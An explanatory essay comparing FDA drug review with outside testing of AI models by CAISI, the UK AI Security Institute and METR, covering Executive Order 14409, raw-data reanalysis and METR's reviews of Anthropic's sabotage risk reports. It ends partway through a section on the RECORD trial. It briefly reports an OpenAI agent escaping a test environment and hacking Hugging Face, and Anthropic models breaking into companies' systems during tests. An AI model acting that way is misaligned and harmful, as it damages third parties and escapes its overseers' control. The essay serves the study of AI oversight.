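# What independent government testing can add to a developer's own AI safety evaluations

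## Who tests drugs and AI models before release

Drug companies and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models run most of the safety tests on their own products. In both industries, an outside body may also examine a product before its release. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for drugs. US law has required companies to give the FDA evidence of a drug's safety since 1938 and of its effectiveness since 1962. A few small institutes, all founded in 2022 or later, examine AI models, and developers in the United States can decline to work with them.

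Decades of drug approvals show what independent testers, who neither build nor sell the product, have caught or missed after a company ran its own tests. The comparable record for AI covers about three years, and much of it is secret.

### How the FDA reviews a drug

The company developing a new drug, called its sponsor, does most of the testing. It designs the trials, pays for them, recruits the clinics and gathers the results, often with help from a firm hired to run trials. The FDA is involved at several points.

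Before a sponsor gives an experimental drug to people, it files an investigational new drug application with the FDA. The application contains laboratory and animal results and the protocol, a written plan that sets out who may take part in the trial, what dose they get, and what the doctors will measure and for how long. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA stops it. Testing usually goes through three phases, from a few dozen volunteers in phase 1 to several hundred or several thousand patients in phase 3. Sponsors normally meet FDA staff before phase 3 to discuss the design. They can also ask for a special protocol assessment, a written FDA opinion on whether a planned trial could support approval. The FDA can therefore influence a trial's design years before it sees a result, though the sponsor can ignore much of its advice at its own risk.

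After the trials, the sponsor applies to the FDA for approval. It submits the protocols, a full report on each trial and the data for each participant, not just totals and averages. For participants who died or dropped out because of a side effect, it also submits the forms the clinic filled in at the time. FDA physicians, statisticians and pharmacologists review all this. They can redo the sponsor's calculations, send inspectors to the clinics and put difficult questions to a committee of outside experts.

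The FDA has 60 days after an application arrives to decide whether it is complete enough to review. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the goal is to finish a standard review within ten months of the end of that period, or a priority review within six, which makes about twelve or eight months from submission. The FDA grants priority review to drugs that would significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. It agreed these goals with industry under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which requires sponsors to pay towards the cost of review. The current agreement runs to September 2027 and commits the agency to meeting the goals for 90% of applications. A drug is not automatically approved if its review is late, and a large addition to the application can push the goal date back by three months. In 2025 the FDA also announced vouchers for drugs that it considers national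 priorities, with a target review time of one to two months.

At the end of its review, the FDA either approves the drug or sends a letter listing the problems that prevent approval. The sponsor cannot lawfully sell the drug without approval. The agency rarely runs trials itself, but in 2019 its scientists published a small trial of how much of the active ingredients in sunscreen passes through the skin into the blood.

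### How developers and outside bodies test an AI model

US federal law does not require a developer, the company that builds an AI model, to get approval before releasing it. The developer tests the model during training and again shortly before release. Capability tests measure the most the model can do, for example whether it can break into a computer network or guide someone through a step in making a pathogen. They depend on elicitation, which means using tools, prompts, extra training and computing time to get the model's best performance. Other tests probe the safeguards, the measures meant to stop harmful use, such as trained refusals, filters and account bans. Developers also test how the model behaves when nobody asks it for anything harmful, for instance whether it deceives its users.

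The developer picks these tests, decides what score would be worrying, grades the answers and publishes the results with the model in a report called a system card. Readers usually get totals, some sample transcripts and the developer's interpretation of both. The card has no equivalent of patient-level data.

Three outside bodies do much of the independent testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute under a 2023 order by President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although most of its published work carries the older abbreviation. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page,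 its mission is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", chiefly in hacking, biology and chemical weapons.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, is part of the government's science and technology department. It dates from November 2023 and tests models from the main American developers under voluntary arrangements. It also works on testing methods. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the institute published technical guidance on gaps in how developers evaluate models during and after training. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California. It is best known for measuring the length of tasks AI models can complete on their own, based on the time skilled people need for the same tasks.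 METR has no government powers and works with whatever access developers choose to give.

CAISI gets access to models through contracts with their developers, the first of which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson said that the two older agreements continued under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says the agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterwards and test in classified settings. Staff from other agencies may take part. Developers also "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which helps CAISI test capabilities because a model that refuses to answer reveals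 little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusal. Meta had still not signed an agreement seven weeks after the announcement, according to Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that their developers had not released. The number is good evidence that government testing has become routine, but NIST did not break it down by model, length of access or findings, so readers can conclude little else from it.

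Since then the public has learned less. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while they implemented a new executive order, a story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. NIST does list a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. But anyone could already download that model, and the public can learn little from the assessment about how American models perform before release.

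CAISI is also small and unsettled. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, ABC News reported. The FDA collects more than $1 billion a year in drug fees alone. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days, his successor left after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics worry that officials could soften or withhold findings to please the industry, while others expect that being closer to the president will bring the centre more influence and perhaps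 more money.

### Executive Order 14409

The new order that officials were implementing is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Section 3, on testing, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the US signals intelligence service) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the following process. NIST, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role.

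1. The agencies build a classified set of benchmarks, or standard tests, for the advanced hacking abilities of AI models, and fix a threshold on them.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development crosses that threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model above the line is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.
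4. Developer and government together choose those trusted partners, which get the model early so that they can secure important systems with it.

Under the same section, none of this may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, "preclearance" or permits, so a developer can release its model without completing any of the steps.

The 30 days are a maximum, and there is no minimum. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) described the window as running up to public release, but the order's wording is narrower. A government team could therefore have a few days with a model, or it could have a month, followed by further weeks in which only banks, hospitals and utilities are using it.

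The order also covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would fall below the threshold. CAISI's own agreements still cover biology and chemistry, so government testing as a whole may not have this gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other ways the order could miss a dangerous model: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to identify the risks. The order also provided no new money.

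Another objection is that the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that this leaves nobody outside the agency to catch a mistake. The proposed remedy is to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. They already have defence contracts and secure facilities, and they take no money from developers. The criticism seems fair and easy to address. It applies less to the FDA, which also sets and applies standards but publishes them along with much of its reasoning, so outsiders can challenge both.

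The process may be less voluntary in practice than the text suggests. In June 2026 the government put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company strengthened their security, as Forlini reported. A developer that has seen this happen to a competitor may not feel entirely free to refuse a test.

A White House official told Axios that the agencies finished the framework on time, at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that officials would not say what the tests measure or how they would report the results. On 4 August, officials went through the text with a group of companies and had no plans to show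 it to anyone else.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from leaks. It covers only models that are closed-source (the developer keeps the model's files to itself), state of the art and a risk to national security, according to the August report in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Models that anyone can download are therefore exempt, and there is no clear definition of "state of the art". Five weeks later, people in the industry still did not know how to approach the government, who would review their models or which models were covered. The September report in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that the framework had no standard for reporting incidents to the public, while the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

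The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). Within days the government gave 132 pages of records to Protect Democracy, a non-profit that had sued for them. Marcus (2026), who saw the pages, judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The government does not appear to have released the full text or announced a revision since.

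On 29 September, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to check that the controls work, and a board committee at each company to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". By November, his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

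### Where a company's own testing can go wrong

A drug sponsor or an AI developer can get a misleading result without anyone lying. This can happen in four places, and a check that is good at exposing problems in one may be useless in another.

The test may be badly designed. A drug trial can be too short to reveal a slow harm, or can compare the new drug with too low a dose of the old one. A hacking test can give the model poor tools and too little computing time, so that a capable model looks harmless. Such weak elicitation is hard to spot from a system card, because a low score can mean either that the model could not do the task or that the testers did not bring out its full ability.

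Another issue is conduct, or whether people carried out the test as planned. Clinics sometimes give the wrong dose or, rarely, invent patients. AI testing had serious failures of conduct in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, as Rozen reported. These incidents, which the developers disclosed themselves, show that a developer's testing can go badly wrong, but they are weak evidence that an outside tester would have noticed the problems.

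Scoring turns the outcomes of a test into numbers. Someone has to decide whether a death was due to heart disease, or whether a model's answer about a virus would have helped an attacker. In medicine this is called adjudication, and ideally the people judging do not know which treatment the patient got. AI developers often use another AI model to score answers, because there are too many for people to read.

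Finally, drug sponsors and AI developers can choose which results to report. A sponsor can publish a favourable trial and withhold an unfavourable one. A developer can omit a test from its system card, or report only an average score that hides the one scenario in which the model did something alarming.

| Where it goes wrong | Example in a drug trial | Example in an AI test | Check that could reveal it |
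|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Trial too short to show a slow harm | Model gets poor tools, so it scores too low | Review of the plan; comparison with other products; a new test |
| Conduct | Clinic invents patients | Model gets out of the test environment | Inspection of sites, records and logs |
| Scoring | Heart death put down to another cause | Grader marks a dangerous answer as harmless | Fresh adjudication by people without a stake |
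| Reporting | Unfavourable trial left out | Failed test missing from the system card | Reanalysis of the raw data; search for withheld results |

Reanalysis, in the last row of the table, means checking someone else's conclusion by analyzing their data again. It can't reveal, for example, heart attacks that a trial never recorded. A new test can show that a model is better at hacking than its system card suggests, but not whether the developer tested badly, scored leniently or left out the worst result.

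### Examining the evidence or testing the product

The main difference between the two systems is therefore that the drug regulator mainly examines the company's evidence, while the AI tester mainly runs new tests on the product.

Much of the reason is practical. A large drug trial takes years and needs thousands of volunteers, so the FDA could not repeat one in a ten-month review even if it had the money. A developer can give a tester access to an AI model in an afternoon, and the tester can run thousands of tasks on it within days. In this respect, government AI testing is more like car safety testing than drug review. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, and ABC News also compares AI testing to this. One difference is that the road safety agency shares its results with the public.

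FDA reviewers see nearly everything the sponsor recorded, but they depend on trials that the sponsor designed, perhaps with some input from them. AI testers can design their own tests, but they usually see little of the developer's raw results and have to work fast. Some AI arrangements don't fit this contrast neatly. The Congressional Research Service expects that developers who join the new US framework may face questions about their training data and their own attack tests, which would bring government testers closer to the FDA's way of working. The external auditors in the September accord would examine a company's procedures more than its product.

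To compare what these checks are worth, it isn't enough to count the problems that they find. The useful quantity is marginal value: the harm avoided because the independent test took place, beyond what the developer's own tests would have avoided, less the test's costs. Written out:

*marginal value = expected harm with the developer's tests alone − expected harm with the independent test added − cost of the independent test*

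By this measure, an independent test that finds a serious flaw can still have negative value if the developer had already found the flaw and was going to fix it, or if the developer hears about the flaw and releases the model unchanged. A test can also be valuable without finding anything, if expecting it made the developer test more carefully. The drawbacks of testing include the staff and computing it requires, the delay, and a security risk, because an agency that collects sensitive details of the most capable models becomes a target for thieves.

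The expected harm with the developer's tests alone is the hard term in the formula to estimate, because once an independent test has taken place, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. For drugs, researchers can sometimes estimate it by comparing the sponsor's analysis with the FDA's review of the same trial, both of which remain publicly available. For AI models, the public seldom sees what the developer believed before the outside test, and since the summer of 2026 it has seldom seen what the American government's testers found either.

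## Recalculating results from the company's raw data

FDA reviewers can reanalyze a trial themselves using the patient-level data that sponsors submit. This costs very little compared with a new trial, and it lets them see how much a result depends on choices the sponsor made.

### How a reanalysis works

Reviewers do roughly four things, not always in this order.

1. They rebuild the main result. The data files have a row for each patient, with the treatment, the dates on which it started and stopped, and anything that went wrong. If the reviewers' total differs from the sponsor's, someone has probably made a programming error or left patients out.
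2. They compare the sponsor's analysis with the plan, which the sponsor should have fixed before anyone knew which patients had received which drug. The plan names the primary endpoint (the outcome by which the trial succeeds or fails), the patients who count and the point at which counting stops. This matters because trials record dozens of outcomes. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking effective on any one outcome, it has a 64% chance of looking effective on at least one of 20 unrelated ones.
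3. They vary the treatment of missing patients. People drop out of trials, often because they feel ill, and any analysis has to assume something about what happened to them afterwards. Reviewers can try a range of assumptions, including pessimistic ones, and see whether the result survives.
4. They recount with stricter or looser definitions of the endpoint, and over shorter or longer periods of follow-up.

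### Celecoxib and the CLASS trial

Celecoxib is an arthritis painkiller that the company G.D. Searle sold as Celebrex. Older painkillers such as ibuprofen can cause bleeding stomach ulcers. Researchers hoped that celecoxib would avoid this because it mainly blocks one of the two related enzymes that the older drugs block. When the FDA approved it, the evidence on serious ulcers was too limited to justify changing the usual stomach warning on the label.

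Searle ran the Celecoxib Long-Term Arthritis Safety Study (CLASS) to get the warning changed. The 7,968 patients took either celecoxib or one of two older painkillers, ibuprofen or diclofenac. The primary endpoint was serious ulcer complications, meaning bleeding, a perforation or a blocked stomach outlet.

The article on the trial in the Journal of the American Medical Association covered six months of treatment and concluded that celecoxib caused fewer ulcers. Its authors already had the data for the full 12 months, which showed no advantage, but did not disclose them, according to the review *Reporting bias in medical research*. Readers could easily assume the trial lasted six months. The summary in the Johns Hopkins Arthritis Center's *Celecoxib (Celebrex®) Long-Term Arthritis Safety Study (CLASS)* describes it as a "6-month" study.

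The FDA's medical officer had data for the whole period. *Medical Officer Review* (Witter, 2000) provides the counts and p-values below, and the combined rates are calculated from its figures for complications and treatment time.

| | Celecoxib | Ibuprofen and diclofenac | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3,987 | 3,981 | |
| Complications, first six months | 11 | 20 | 0.092 |
| Rate per 100 patient-years | 0.76 | 1.45 | |
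| Complications, whole trial | 17 | 21 | 0.450 |
| Rate per 100 patient-years | 0.73 | 0.95 | |

The complication rate on celecoxib was 47% lower than on the older drugs over the first six months, and 23% lower over the whole trial. After month six, patients on celecoxib had six further complications and patients on the older drugs had one. Neither difference in rates is statistically significant, since by convention researchers require a p-value below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drugs were equally safe.

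The original plan did not include a separate six-month analysis, which Searle added later. Searle had intended to continue the trial until every patient had had the chance to take part for 26 weeks and there had been either 20 complications in each of the trial's two halves or 45 in all. After consulting the FDA, it stopped a little short of this because new complications had almost stopped occurring. Searle defended the six-month analysis by arguing that six months was a clinically meaningful period and matched the only earlier trial of this kind. It also argued that patients at high risk of ulcers had dropped out of the ibuprofen and diclofenac groups faster, which made the older drugs look safer after six months than they were.

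The argument about dropouts is worth considering, because only 57% of patients completed six months. By then 22% of the diclofenac group had left because of side effects, against 18% on celecoxib. But in the ibuprofen group, where complications stopped altogether after month six, the figure was only 19%. That group did lose more patients overall than the celecoxib group, but most of the extra dropouts left because the drug wasn't working or because they hadn't followed the protocol. Searle may still have been partly right, since a patient with a sore stomach can stop turning up.

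Another recount in Witter's review included six complications that the trial's rules had excluded because of their timing, for example on the second day of treatment. This barely changed the p-values, which rose from 0.092 to 0.112 at six months and from 0.450 to 0.474 over the full period. Under a stricter definition of bleeding, there were 17 complications on celecoxib and 14 on the older drugs. Leaving out the fifth of patients who took aspirin gave a significant result at six months (p = 0.037), but Witter noted that nobody had planned this comparison in advance, and the result was not significant over the whole trial (p = 0.185).

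Most of these numbers came from Searle's own submission, which Witter's tables cite. In the trade press, Pink Sheet's *Pharmacia/Pfizer Celebrex* also reported that the 13-month study found no significant difference in serious complications, though it did find one on a broader endpoint that added symptomatic ulcers. Unlike a journal reader, the FDA had data for the full period and the study plan from Searle, and its reviewers had no stake in the half with the better-looking results. Outsiders could then use the review. The consumer group Public Citizen quoted Witter's conclusion when it argued that celecoxib should carry the same warning as the older drugs.

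The longer data don't prove that celecoxib has no advantage, either. There were only 38 complications, so by a rough calculation the true rate on celecoxib could be anywhere from 59% lower to 46% higher than on the older drugs. Most trials of drugs of this type found fewer side effects in the upper gut, according to *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*. So the article may well have been right about the drug, even though its account of the trial was misleading.

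### Antidepressants in the journals and at the FDA

People remember CLASS because it went wrong, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Turner and colleagues (2008) studied the question more systematically. They took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants and searched for the matching journal articles. The trials had 12,564 patients in total, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*. The FDA judged 51% of the trials positive, but 94% of the trials published in journals looked positive there.

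Much of this gap comes from unpublished trials rather than from analysis. Journals did not publish 23 of the 74 trials, and the FDA had judged 22 of those negative or questionable. Of the 51 published trials, the FDA considered 37, or 73%, positive. The missing trials therefore account for the rise from 51% to 73%. The rise from 73% to 94% came from 11 trials that the FDA did not consider positive but the articles presented as positive.

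A reanalysis can catch this second part. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* extended the collection to 105 trials and found ten negative ones that had been published as positive, because the articles left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the primary endpoint with a secondary one. Nobody could have worked this out from the articles alone. The effect on doctors' picture of the drugs was moderate. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* found that the benefit of each of the 12 drugs was 10% to 41% smaller in the FDA's data.

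Turner's comparison shows how far the journals differed from the FDA's reading, but not how far the sponsors' applications did, because the sponsors had submitted all 74 trials and the FDA went on to approve all 12 drugs. The study is therefore better evidence about what happens when people see only what the company chooses to publish, which is roughly the position of someone reading an AI developer's system card.

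### How often a reanalysis changes the conclusion

Ebrahim and colleagues (2014) collected 37 published reanalyses of trials and found that 13 (35%) reached a different conclusion from the original. Naudet and colleagues (2018) tried to rerun the analyses themselves for 37 trials from the BMJ and PLOS Medicine, two journals that require authors to share data. Only 17 teams shared their data. Naudet and colleagues reproduced the results of 14 of those 17 trials, although this took substantial effort and correspondence with the trial authors, according to *The academic impact of Open Science*.

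Selection can explain most of the apparent contradiction between these findings. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 trials have a conclusion that would change on reanalysis. Researchers might publish a reanalysis of one in ten of those, because they had suspicions or because a reversal is easier to publish, but of only one in a hundred of the rest. That would give five reversals and nine or ten confirmations, so about 34% of the published reanalyses would report a changed conclusion, although only 5% of trials had the problem. Ebrahim's figure is also harder to interpret because few of the reanalyses were by independent authors. A team that reanalyzes its own trial often wants to try a new method, which is different from an outsider checking the result.

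Naudet's sample is probably biased in the opposite direction, since teams with tidy, correct files have less to fear from sharing them. Three of the 17 results, or 18%, could not be reproduced. If all 20 teams that didn't share had also failed, the rate would be 62%, and if none had, it would be 8%. Failing to reproduce a number is also less serious than reversing a conclusion. For an ordinary trial, the share of conclusions that would change is probably closer to Naudet's 18% than to Ebrahim's 35%, and could well be lower than both.

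A regulator can avoid the selection problem by demanding the data for every trial in an application. Journals have found it hard to get trial data shared. Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues (2022), in *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals*, compared 65 trials from before a data-sharing policy with 65 from after it, and found no association between the policy and sharing. Even when researchers can get the data, they seldom use them to check the original result. *Social media attention and citations of published outputs from re-use* counted only three reanalyses among the published re-uses of data from three sharing platforms.

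A reanalysis that reverses a trial's result doesn't always correct an error. PACE was a trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome. Wilshire and colleagues reanalyzed its data using an early version of the analysis plan and reported that the treatments had no effect. In *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*, the trial's own researchers replied that the later, approved plan was the valid one. They also objected that the critics had left out one of the four treatment groups and had corrected for multiple comparisons by multiplying p-values by five or six, when multiplying by two would have been enough. When a plan changes during a trial, people can dispute which version counts, and Searle made eight changes to the CLASS protocols, all while the treatment assignments were still secret.

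### When the data are false

All this assumes that the patients were real. John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, developed a check on this that needs only a trial's summary table. If researchers assigned patients at random, the groups' starting characteristics, such as average age, will differ only by chance. Groups that are too alike or too different suggest that something went wrong or that someone made up the numbers. In 2012 Carlisle applied the check to a single researcher's trials, and the investigation that followed led to the retraction of 172 papers, according to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*.

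So summaries can expose fraud, at least on that scale. Patient-level data should expose more of it, because a spreadsheet may contain blocks of copied rows or impossible combinations of readings that don't show up in an average. Carlisle (2021) examined trials submitted to the journal Anaesthesia and judged that 44% of those with patient-level data contained false data, compared with 2% of those for which he had only the manuscript.

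The 22-fold difference in detection may overstate what the spreadsheets added, because the journal didn't choose the inspected trials at random. It was more likely to obtain the spreadsheet when it already had a reason to worry, so false data were probably more common in that group. If both groups contained the same share of false trials, the extra data let the journal catch 22 times as many. If 98% of the uninspected trials were sound, the data may have done little more than confirm the editors' suspicions. The truth is presumably somewhere in between. A clean test would be to judge each trial twice, first from the manuscript and then from the spreadsheet.

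The journal has since removed part of the problem. For nine months it requested patient-level data and code for every trial it sent to peer review, suspicious or not (Bramley 2024, *Ask, and it shall be given you*), though authors could still fail to send them. It would also be a mistake to extend the 44% to drug applications, because a large commercial trial has monitors who visit its clinics and a regulator who may inspect them, and many trials submitted to journals have neither.

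### A regulator that has mostly worked from summaries

If raw data made a big difference to approvals, a regulator without them should often reach different decisions from one that has them. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the European Union, offers a rough test. EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation* explains that companies have normally sent the agency summaries, or listings of individual patients as PDF files, which are awkward to analyze. The agency can ask for the raw data files but has not routinely done so.

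Kashoki and colleagues (2020), a team from both agencies, compared the FDA's and the EMA's decisions on 107 applications between 2014 and 2016. According to a legal summary that Paquet co-wrote, the agencies agreed at first decision in 91% of cases, and in 98% once companies had resubmitted applications or asked for a second look. Brennan (2019) reported in *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval* that the FDA at first declined eight drugs that the EMA approved, but later approved all eight.

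This is decent evidence that reanalysis by the FDA rarely leads to a different final decision from Europe's, but it doesn't show that reanalysis is useless. Most applications succeed, so some agreement is expected by chance. Two agencies that each approved nine in ten drugs at random would agree 82% of the time. The FDA's check also benefits European assessors, because a company that expects the FDA to go through its data has little reason to send the EMA a more favorable version. The comparison can't show what companies would submit if neither agency reanalyzed their data.

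A tally of approvals also misses disputes like CLASS, which was about a warning label on a drug already on sale. A stricter review may have contributed to the eight early refusals, but the figures don't show whether patient-level data played any part. When a company applied to the FDA first, the EMA sometimes reviewed different data, according to FDAnews' *FDA and EMA on the Same Page for Most Drug Approval Decisions*.

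In 2022 the EMA began a pilot in which companies could volunteer patient-level data with their applications. *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* reports the EMA's interim findings from the first five applications and a survey of the people involved. Of respondents, 83% saw some added value for assessment and 93% for choosing which clinics to inspect. Assessors had fewer questions for companies because they could answer some themselves. Participants thought statistical analysis was most useful for complex applications and for drugs whose balance of benefit and risk was disputed.

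By December 2025 the pilot had taken on thirteen applications, and its organisers called it successful in EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026). That is a bit generous, because the companies were volunteers, the people who rated the analyses had often requested or done them, and the interim report describes no drug whose approval depended on the data. Still, the pilot will run until the end of 2026, and a new EU law will require electronic trial data with most first applications to the EMA, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026). In 2025 the agency expected that law to come into force in 2028 or later, according to EMA's *Follow-up on the clinical study data pilot* (2025).

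### Raw data from AI tests

The AI equivalent of patient-level data is the full transcript of every run, including each prompt, each step the model took and each result its tools returned. A reviewer would also need the scoring code, which defines the endpoint, and the elicitation settings, such as the number of attempts and the computing time, which correspond to the dose in a drug trial. A record of when the developer chose its tests and thresholds would serve as the trial plan.

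Crashed runs are like patients who drop out of a clinical trial. Suppose a model attempts 100 hacking tasks and solves 40, while 20 runs crash. The developer can report a success rate of 40%, or leave out the crashes and report 50%. Either might be reasonable. A reviewer could use the logs to see whether the test computer failed or the model broke something itself, and whether the crashes were mostly on the hard tasks. Without the logs, the reviewer might not know that any runs had crashed.

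With such a package, a competent team could probably complete all four steps of a reanalysis in days. Outsiders don't seem to get one routinely. The closest public equivalents are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first was the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. Two more detailed reviews followed in 2026, both about Claude Opus 4.6.

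The first concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that the model might take on its own. METR received the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal critique of it, and answers to more than two dozen questions (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). The answers revealed problems that the report had not mentioned. An automated scan for training tasks that rewarded power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, though Anthropic had then done a basic check by hand. A test of whether the model could carry out a side task unnoticed had methodological flaws, and the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors.

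A staff survey was the clearest case of something that only raw data could settle. Most of Anthropic's other tests of research ability had become too easy for the model, so the company relied heavily on asking 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could be turned into a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that none of them thought so. Five had at first answered that this was likely or already possible, as Anthropic disclosed in the system card, and said no only after the company followed up. METR pointed this out in the sabotage review and accepted that all five had changed their answers.

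For its next review, which covered Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, METR received the list of survey questions and details of the follow-up. One of the five employees had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) classed this as a significant issue. The questions were also weak because the most sceptical answer available was a probability below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have counted as evidence that the risk was very low. The survey's introduction also told employees that Anthropic would use the survey to help rule the dangerous level of ability in or out, which may have influenced their answers.

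These reviews changed the text of the reports more than their conclusions. After Anthropic revised the sabotage report, METR dropped two significant and six minor objections. After the second review, METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result and to add that the question had assumed only "modest" improvements to the software around the model. METR agreed both times that the risk was very low. But in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR judged Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed if it had had only that evidence. It agreed partly because of its own tests and partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of science, which is evidence that nobody has before a release.

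METR's position was also weaker than an FDA statistician's. Its lists of what it received include neither full transcripts nor scoring code, and it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations with employees. It was checking an argument with extra documents and the right to ask questions, which is closer to how the EMA has worked. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, whereas a drug sponsor has no veto over the FDA's review. Anthropic had METR reword one minor point in the sabotage review and nothing in the other, and METR wants to limit such powers to redactions in future.

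METR has had broader access in other projects, though mostly for purposes other than recalculation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. According to a METR progress report (2026), one METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems to test the software that monitors those agents.

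All of this depended on the developers' consent, as government testing in the United States does, and outside review has not become automatic even at Anthropic. The company published another risk report in August 2026. The blogger thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

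## Scoring ambiguous outcomes again

A reanalysis normally uses the labels in the data file without rechecking them. Suppose that two groups of 2,000 patients have 60 heart attacks each, but doctors record ten of those in the drug group as something else, such as indigestion. The drug will appear to cut heart attacks by 17%, and every statistician who uses those labels will get the same wrong result.

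Mistakes unrelated to the treatment do less damage. If doctors miss one heart attack in six in both groups, both counts fall to 50 and the comparison still comes out even. Mistakes that depend on the treatment can bias the comparison. This can easily happen in an open-label trial, where doctors and patients know who is taking which drug. A doctor who trusts the new drug may look less hard for a heart problem in someone taking it, without meaning to deceive anyone.

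### How blind adjudication works

Blind adjudication is the usual remedy. The FDA has relied on it for possible suicidal events in antidepressant trials, for example. It has five steps:

1. Select the cases. Staff search the records for anything that might be an event, including cases that the clinic didn't report as one.
2. Hide the treatment. Someone removes the drug's name from each file, along with clues to it, such as other medicines the patient took.
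3. Fix the definitions before anyone judges a case, for instance how high a blood marker must be to count as a heart attack.
4. Give each file to two judges who work separately.
5. Send disagreements to a committee, which still doesn't know the treatment.

Judges who do all this properly can still judge only the files they receive. The RECORD trial led to a long dispute over which files its judges had received.

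### Rosiglitazone and the RECORD trial

Rosiglitazone is a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia. *Rosiglitazone* (Cohen, 2010) reports that the EMA rejected the drug in 1999, then approved it in 2000 on condition that GSK run two more studies. One of them was RECORD, an open-label trial that ran from 2001 to 2008. Its 4,447 patients took either a combination that included rosiglitazone or a combination of two older drugs, metformin and a sulfonylurea.

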